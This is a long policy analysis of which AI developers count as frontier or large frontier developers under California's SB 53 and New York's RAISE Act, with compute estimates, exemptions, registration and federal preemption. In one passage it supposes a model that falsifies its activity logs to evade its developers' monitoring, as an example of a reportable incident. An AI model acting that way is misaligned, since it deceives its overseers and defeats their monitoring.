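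Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published enough to estimate its training compute directly. It trained its Inkling model from scratch and released it in July 2026 with 975 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives the training data as 45 trillion tokens. The formula puts the original run at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. Inkling would be a frontier model only if reinforcement learning used eight times as much compute as the original run, which seems unlikely for a company's first release. The company has since introduced Inkling 2 Small, whose name suggests that a larger model of the same generation may follow.

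Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is much harder to assess because it has published no model. It has no product or revenue, but investors valued it at $32 billion, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). In July 2026 the company said that its research was now "worth scaling" and that an investment from Nvidia would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. It did not disclose how much compute it had. A four-month run of 10^26 operations takes about 24,000 H100s, so SSI would have enough after a tenfold increase if it had 2,400 in July. SSI has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so 2,400 H100s would be a small number for it.

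SSI's revenue is easier to judge than its compute. Even if it had all $7 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $280 million a year, well below the revenue threshold for large developers. Nvidia's revenue would count toward that threshold only if its undisclosed stake in SSI gave it control.

Other start-ups are trying to compete with far less compute. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active. Arcee would have to train it on almost 1,300 trillion tokens to reach the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It also reports that a second run, with ten times as much compute as the first and a cost of about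 $4 million, beat every open base model at predicting text. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so Magic's larger run took roughly 1.6 × 10^24, a sixtieth of the threshold. If Magic's method also works for customers' practical tasks, a start-up could build a leading open model without approaching either law's threshold.

### A laboratory that releases nothing

If SSI trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and let only its own researchers use it, the company would be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a transparency report, because it would have deployed nothing.

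A private release can count as deployment. If SSI gave ten companies private access to its model for their everyday work, it would need a report because it would be making the model available to third parties. It wouldn't need one to let an outside group test the model for dangerous abilities, because there is an exception for development and evaluation. That exception would probably also cover Nvidia engineers who helped SSI run the model on new chips.

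Selling what a model produces also does not seem to count as deploying it. A laboratory could use its model to design drugs and sell the designs, or to trade shares, without giving anyone else access to the model. It could earn a great deal this way without having to publish a transparency report. But if it earned more than $500 million in a calendar year, it would have to publish a framework from the following January and send California regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model.

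Until then, the main safety duty is incident reporting. If SSI's engineers found that, outside any test, the model had falsified its activity logs to evade their monitoring, and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, SSI would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the state's reporting form must include a question on whether an incident "was associated with internal use", so the act clearly covers incidents at laboratories that have released nothing.

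The public may never learn of such a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027 will be anonymized. An outsider might therefore be unable to tell that the laboratory was a frontier developer.

SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. If it did all its work there, used no servers in New York and released nothing, the RAISE Act probably wouldn't apply to its model. Reflection could not avoid New York's incident rules in the same way, because it would be developing its model in the state.

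### Chip and software companies

Nvidia, Apple, IBM and Databricks would each become a large frontier developer as soon as they started training a frontier model. Their known models appear to be well below the compute threshold. The table gives compute estimates for Nvidia and for Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses. The estimates cover the original training run but not reinforcement learning.

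| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | up to 50 billion | 25 trillion (assumed) | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Databricks DBRX | 2024 | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 |

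Epoch AI gives the same figure for Nemotron-4 340B and grades it "high-precision". The figures for Nemotron 3 Super come from *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia's 2024 model, took more compute than either of the newer models because it used all its parameters for every token. Nemotron 3 Ultra would have needed to train on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold.

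Nvidia makes the chips used to train AI models, so a hardware shortage is unlikely to stop it from training a much larger model. A single decision to do so could lead it to exceed the threshold, and outsiders might not hear about that decision for months.

Databricks' figure is old, and the company could have trained a larger model since. IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Small, from 2025, has only 9 billion active parameters and would have to be trained on about 1,850 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

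In 2024, Apple described training its main server model on 8,192 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At the 52% utilization Apple reported, those chips would need 2.7 years to perform 10^26 operations. But in January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. If Apple further trains a Gemini model that is already above 10^26 operations, Apple is a large frontier developer under the cumulative reading, however little compute it adds.

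Companies outside the technology industry train large models too. Epoch AI estimates that Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about the same as Inkling.

Most such companies will probably adapt an existing model instead. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, developed its Thomson-1.0-Large model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and said the final training run cost under $450,000. At $2 an hour, that would pay for about 225,000 H100 chip-hours, or 3 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilization. The company would have to repeat the run about 300 times for its own compute to reach the 10^26-operation threshold.

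### Open-weight developers in China

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations includes none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, but it does include models from three other Chinese developers, which are in the table for comparison.

| Developer and model | Released | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-4-Plus | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| ByteDance Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Model size and data |
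| Huawei Pangu Ultra | 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Model size and data |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (base model) | 2026 | about 8 × 10^24 | Magic's comparison |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's figure |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 5.9 × 10^24 | Model size and data |

The highest figure is probably too high. Epoch AI appears to have derived it from test scores. When Epoch checked this method on three Chinese models whose compute it knew, all three estimates were too high, and the one for Qwen2.5 72B was almost twice the true figure. Chinese developers seem to have got better scores from a given amount of compute than the method assumes.

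The DeepSeek V4 Pro figure is also rough. Magic says it matched DeepSeek's base model with about 50 times fewer operations, and 50 times half of GPT-3's compute is about 8 × 10^24. That excludes reinforcement learning. If later training made up 85% of the total, as Cursor reports for Composer 2.5, the finished model would have taken about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold.

Alibaba is the least certain of the three because it hasn't disclosed the compute used to train its recent models. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token and would need to be trained on about 980 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. Alibaba also has larger models whose weights it hasn't released, and it has the money and data centers for a frontier training run.

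Despite their low compute, these developers have built leading models. Marshall reports that the best Chinese models outperformed both Beam and Meta's larger Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working through a command line. Some of the most capable open-weight models available to Americans may therefore be outside both laws.

If one of these developers crossed the compute threshold, it would be a frontier developer, because neither act exempts foreign companies. Alibaba would immediately be a large frontier developer. Whether DeepSeek would be one might depend on High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng also founded, because the fund's revenue would count if Liang controls both. Moonshot's status might depend on Alibaba, which bought about 36% of Moonshot in 2024. Later investors have probably reduced that share, and a court would look at whether Alibaba directs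 Moonshot in practice.

The developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released the weights, though a state would have the same difficulty collecting penalties in China as in France or Canada.

The cumulative reading could have greater consequences for American companies that fine-tune the model, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen. They would be frontier developers too, and California and New York could enforce their laws against them much more easily than against Alibaba.

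### Video, biology and driving models

Specialized models have so far used too little compute for the definition of a foundation model to matter much. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology, audio or game-playing model above even 10^25 operations. Among video models, it thought OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 had probably passed that figure and Meta's Movie Gen was slightly below it. It was not confident that two Chinese video models, Kling and Seedance, were below 10^25.

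If the maker of a video generator like Kling trained its next version with 2 × 10^26 operations, it could avoid both laws only by showing that the model fails at least one part of the definition.

The model would almost certainly count as "trained on a broad data set". Its training clips would show people, animals, machines, weather and many other things, and neither act requires the data to combine text, images and sound.

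It is less obvious that the developer designed it for "generality of output," but a general video generator probably qualifies because it can produce many kinds of content within its medium. The developer could argue that a model that produces only video is not general, but that argument would also exclude a chatbot that produces only text, and the drafters plainly meant to cover chatbots.

The developer's best argument is about the third part, which requires a model to be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". It could argue that making advertisements, cartoons and film scenes is all one task, making a video. That argument has weakened as video models have improved. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that Veo 3 could pick out objects in an image, detect edges and solve simple mazes without being trained for those tasks. Developers also use video models to simulate surroundings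 for robots. A large video generator would therefore probably be a foundation model, though a court could disagree.

A driving model that turns camera images into steering and braking would probably fail the second and third parts, even if its maker trained it on billions of miles of footage. The result could change if the maker started with a general model of text and images. A maker that trained that general model itself, using more than 10^26 operations, would be a frontier developer even if it sold only driving software.

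Biology models are harder to classify. A model trained on DNA from every kind of living thing has broad training data, and scientists can use it to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. But it can't write a letter or a computer program, so its maker could reasonably argue that its output isn't general. Both acts list expert-level help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks, yet they might not cover a model built for biology, even though they would cover a video generator. Because the definition depends on how general a model is, the makers of a dangerous but specialized model would have no duties, however much compute they used.

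### Universities and non-profit organizations

The RAISE Act exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026). If Columbia University trained a frontier model for a research project, the act would not require it to produce a transparency report or incident reports.

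The words "to the extent" limit the exemption to research. Publishing the model alongside a scientific paper would probably still count as research. If Columbia licensed the same model to a bank, the licensing would be hard to describe as academic research, and the act could apply. The exemption covers only the university, so a start-up that trained the model jointly with Columbia couldn't rely on it, nor could a company founded by former Columbia researchers.

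A second exemption covers the Empire AI consortium and a related institute. New York universities share a computing center through the consortium. The exemption has no "to the extent" clause, so it seems to cover everything the consortium does. A company that rented the consortium's computers to train its own model would still be the developer and would not be exempt.

Universities outside New York get no exemption, even if New Yorkers use their models. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a general language model that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built from scratch. The compute test excludes the university in practice. The paper compares the model with others of about 72 billion parameters, and a model of that size would need about 230 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

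California has no equivalent exemption. Legislators praised the state's "remarkable public and private universities" in SB 53's findings, but the definitions don't mention universities. Stanford, a private university, would almost certainly be a "person" under the act. It takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, research grants and other sources. If all of that counts as gross revenue, Stanford would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model.

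As a public body, the University of California has a better argument that SB 53 doesn't cover it. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. The court relied partly on a presumption that general words in a statute don't cover government bodies if covering them would interfere with their public functions. SB 53 doesn't define "person", and the university could argue that the word should be read the same way there, though no court has decided the point.

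SB 53 also calls for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be part of the University of California if possible. The planning begins only if the legislature funds it. The act does not exempt CalCompute's users.

Neither act exempts non-profit organizations. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models and training data, appears to be far below the compute threshold. Its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, released in March 2025, would have had to be trained on about 520 trillion tokens to reach it.

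The revenue test could be harder on a well-funded non-profit than on a start-up. Ordinary American accounting rules count donations as revenue, but not money from investors. If two laboratories each began a frontier training run after raising $600 million the previous year, one from donors and the other from shareholders, the first could count as a large frontier developer and the second only as a frontier developer. The non-profit could argue that "gross revenues" means income from business.

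## How coverage will be established, and how it could change

New York will publish a list of the companies that register with it as large frontier developers. California keeps no public register. In both states, each developer first decides for itself whether it meets the law's definitions. Those definitions could change, because California must review its own every year and the federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI.

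### New York's register

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the cost of administering the act. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes.

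In the New York State Senate's copy of the section, the statement must give the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, and the addresses of its main office and each office in New York. It must also name the developer's principal owners and three people officials can contact. The section doesn't require the developer to name its models or disclose its revenue or training compute. But DIGIT can ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The register would be much more useful if DIGIT asked which model had passed 10^26 operations.

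A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the frontier model changes. DIGIT could therefore learn that a start-up had sold its model outright to a bank, even though the bank would not have to register unless it was also a large frontier developer.

The section gives newcomers no grace period. A large software company planning to begin its first frontier training run in New York in March 2027 would have to file a statement before the run started, because it could not lawfully develop the model without a current one.

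Registered developers pay for administering the act in "pro rata shares", but the section doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the work costs $6 million a year and three companies register, equal shares would be $2 million each. If shares were based on revenue, a company with 90% of the group's combined revenue would pay $5.4 million. Either way, each new registrant lowers the others' bills, so registered companies have a small financial reason to point out a rival that hasn't registered.

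After a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer that doesn't register the assessments it owes plus $1,000 for each day without a statement. The larger risk comes from the attorney general. A company that wrongly thinks it is outside the act has probably not published a frontier AI framework either, and that failure alone can cost up to $1 million for a first violation.

It is less clear how the state will pursue companies that don't register. Chip Dispatch reported that a spokesperson declined to give specifics when the portal opened. It named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that would have to register, but did not name any company that had already registered. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported that the governor's September announcement identified no developers and gave no assessment amounts. Section 1428 requires DIGIT to publish the list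 of filers but sets no date for publication.

DIGIT is still small. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who will oversee the act's rollout as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other Department of Financial Services staff are helping, and the department expects to hire more.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that DIGIT can also make rules. A rule can't contradict the statute, so DIGIT could not raise the 10^26 compute threshold or lower the revenue threshold. It might be able to settle some questions the definitions leave open, such as whether "gross revenues" includes donations or whether a developer must count the compute a model uses to generate text during reinforcement learning. A court could still reject a rule that stretched the definitions too far.

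### Companies missing from the list

Smaller frontier developers will not appear on New York's list because only large ones register. If Reflection trained a frontier model at its New York headquarters in 2027, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but the public would have no official way to know it was covered.

The list will also omit large developers whose models never reach New York. California law could require a laboratory that trained and used its model only in California, and released nothing, to produce a framework and regular risk summaries, even though the laboratory would not have to register with DIGIT.

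Companies that misjudge whether they are covered are a harder problem. A developer might leave reinforcement learning out of its compute total, or overlook an affiliate's revenue. DIGIT can question a registered developer through its named contacts, but section 1428 gives the office no express power to demand training records from a company that hasn't filed. Outside estimates of compute are usually too uncertain to establish that a company near the threshold has exceeded it.

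Employees are probably the best source of evidence because they can see the chip records and may know how much compute the company intends to use. Spangler reported that in September 2026 the attorney general's office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers with information about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT. Such a report might lead officials to ask why the developer wasn't registered, although it wouldn't establish how much compute the model took.

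The attorney general has more power to investigate than section 1428 gives DIGIT. James's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported in November that James had chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit and that hiring was under way. In a lawsuit, the unit could seek a company's training records and make the company defend its count.

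A company's presence on the list will be strong but not conclusive evidence of coverage. A company unsure about its reinforcement learning compute might register to be safe, since the assessment could cost less than a dispute. Unless DIGIT asks for more than the section requires, the list also won't show whether a company registered because of a model it trained alone or because it accepted the cumulative reading for a model it had modified.

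### Self-assessment in California

SB 53 doesn't require developers to register or tell the state that they are covered. A company compares its records with the definitions and, if it concludes that it is a large frontier developer, publishes a framework. Outsiders can look for a framework or transparency report that refers to SB 53, as xAI's first framework did. If they find nothing, the company may not be covered, may not have deployed a frontier model yet, or may be violating the law.

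California will nevertheless receive information that could serve as a private list of the companies that consider themselves covered. Large frontier developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, directs developers to file these summaries and incident reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Officials there can see which companies have filed, but they can't tell from the filings whether a company that hasn't filed should have.

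Little of this will become public, because SB 53 exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report on disclosures by covered employees. But ZwillGen describes the report as anonymized and aggregated, so it is unlikely to identify the developers.

New York's list may therefore become the best public evidence of who is covered in California. The definitions are almost identical, so a company that registers in New York would find it awkward to tell California's attorney general that it is not a large frontier developer. But it could still point to the few differences between the acts, such as New York's broader definition of "person".

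*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report's account also points to a weakness in self-assessment, because officials can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but a company that decides the law doesn't cover it won't publish one.

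The report's contributors have ties to both the government and the companies the law regulates. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another writer has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### California's review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes it thinks SB 53 needs in what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. It accepted public input on each definition through an online form until the end of May 2026, and told contributors that it might publish their responses under their names. In August 2026, the state's index of official reports listed the January deadline but no filed report (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions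 Code*).

SB 53 gives the department a separate aim for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. "Frontier developer" should apply to companies that train frontier models and "are themselves at the frontier" of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

That last aim matters to the dispute over modified models, since nobody would describe a hotel chain that fine-tunes an open-weight model as at the frontier of AI. The department could recommend wording that counts only the developer's own compute, or that requires a minimum amount of further training, like the one in SB 1047. A company could also cite the aim in court to support the person-specific reading, although the aim guides future recommendations and doesn't change the current definition.

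The department must also take five considerations into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance. The recommendations must align with a definition in federal law or regulation where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can work out their status before they start training or deploying a model.
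4. How complicated it is to decide whether a company or model is covered.
5. Whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The compute test does fairly well on the third consideration, since a developer chooses the model's size and training data before a run begins. The revenue test is less predictable. A company that starts a four-month run in November knows its class for November and December, but its class for January and February depends on its revenue for the current year, which hasn't ended.

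The present definitions are simple to apply for a developer far from the 10^26 threshold but hard to apply for one close to it, which has to decide how to count branches, restarted runs and compute used to generate training text. The department could recommend counting rules for these cases without changing the threshold.

The definitions' greatest weakness is that outsiders have trouble verifying which developers meet them. Even Epoch AI's most reliable compute estimates could be off by a factor of three, and private companies don't have to publish their revenue. California could require covered developers to disclose their compute totals, but a company that believed it was below the threshold would have no duty to disclose anything. To check those companies, the state would need a lower threshold for reporting. For example, it could require any developer that passed 5 × 10^25 operations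 to report its total confidentially, without imposing other duties. The state would still rely on companies' own totals, but officials would know which companies' totals to examine.

These considerations conflict. A test of what a model can do would track danger more closely than compute does, and outsiders could repeat it on a released model. But the developer wouldn't know the result until it had trained the model. A spending test like Anthropic's would cover well-funded start-ups but add another private figure for companies to calculate and outsiders to guess.

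California's legislature would have to enact any change. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, while an urgency bill could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote. Any change would separate California's definitions from New York's unless New York made the same change. DIGIT must publish its own annual report, in which it can propose changes to the RAISE Act.

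### How many models will pass the line

Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts a model as notable if, for example, it is highly cited, is widely used or was the best of its kind when it appeared.

To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, the performance that money buys and the length of training. It then assumed that compute would be spread across models in roughly the historical pattern, with a few large runs and many smaller ones, and adjusted that pattern for the number of models it expected to come close to the largest run. It ran three scenarios:

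| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The number of covered developers will be much smaller than the number of models, because one company can train several. For example, thirty models could come from six companies.

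Epoch AI also counts models differently from the statutes. It counts a base model and the versions developers make by training it further as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model must publish a transparency report for that version. The projection also leaves out models that developers never reveal, which both laws can cover.

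Events since May 2025 offer only a rough check. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, to about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. Growth may have slowed, but it seems at least as likely that developers have done larger runs without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. A count of known models above the threshold would therefore probably be too low.

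### Raising or lowering the line

Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Orrick calls this prospect "scope creep" and regards California's annual review as the legislature's answer to it.

The argument for raising the compute threshold is strongest if the law is meant to track the most advanced models. If the largest training run kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would use about 5 × 10^29 operations by the start of 2030, roughly 5,000 times today's threshold. The developer of a model at today's threshold might then be a university or a modest start-up, and officials would have to find the important incident reports and risk summaries among many more filings.

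But a model doesn't become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. The laws define catastrophic risk by the absolute amount of harm, and better training methods will probably make a 10^26-operation model in 2030 more capable than one trained with the same compute today. The smallest newly covered developers would also have few obligations, since the heavier duties fall only on large developers.

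If the threshold were raised to 10^27 soon, it would be above the central estimate for every training run that Epoch AI knows of. The leading laboratories may well have passed that level in private, but no published estimate would show that the law covered anyone.

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would not need repeated legislation. But if it were set at a tenth of the largest known run, it would now be about 5 × 10^25, half the present figure. Developers would also find it hard to use, because a rival's secret training run could change their status. That would make coverage harder to predict and verify, and California has asked the department to improve both.

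There is also a case for lowering the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), reviewing state bills that followed SB 1047, noted the concern that regulation can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would cover MAI-Base-2 and probably several of Mistral's models. It would also cover models that are now unremarkable, and the number of covered models would grow quickly.

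A compromise would be to keep the 10^26 threshold for incident reports and the basic transparency report, and raise it only for frameworks and risk summaries. The state would still learn of accidents involving older or smaller models without asking every developer for a full account of its risk management. This would make the statutes more complicated, but it would let them require accident reports from more developers than they require to plan for a catastrophe.

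### Illinois and other states

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Chip Dispatch reports that SB 315 has similar requirements to the other two laws but also requires independent audits of safety compliance, which California's legislators dropped from SB 53.

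Audits could affect coverage at companies that already accept that the law applies to them. An auditor with access to training records might notice that a company had left a stage of reinforcement learning out of its compute count and released a frontier model without a report. A company that considered itself outside the law would have no reason to hire an auditor.

Each state applies its own definitions, so a developer's status in California or New York may not carry over to Illinois. Other states could add more differences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. If the states agree on frameworks but set different compute or revenue thresholds, a company could be a large developer in one state and have no duties in another.

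New York may also revisit its own law. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul plans to make AI regulation a major topic of her next State of the State address. She may not propose new definitions, though, since her recent AI measures have dealt with subjects as different as chatbot toys and data centers.

### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the one change that could remove every developer from both acts at once. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and announced a task force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it in court. In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

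The federal government can override SB 53 or the RAISE Act only through an act of Congress, a regulation Congress has authorized, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress was doing little to regulate AI by late October 2026. New York opened its registration portal two weeks later. Companies therefore have to prepare for 1 January as though both laws will apply.

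A constitutional challenge might succeed only in part. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. An AI developer could make a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would answer that a framework describes the company's own safety practices and doesn't force it to take a position on a political issue. If the developer won, it might no longer have to publish a framework, but it would still be a large frontier developer with a duty to report incidents.

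Congress could also replace the state definitions with its own. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a bill that would require "covered developers" to be able to slow or shut down their AI systems. Anthropic has proposed a federal test with a lower compute threshold and a spending criterion, which would cover a different group of companies from the state laws.

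A federal definition could affect California even if Congress left state laws in place. The Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allowed, and the legislature would decide whether to adopt them. New York has no such requirement, so the two states could cover different companies.
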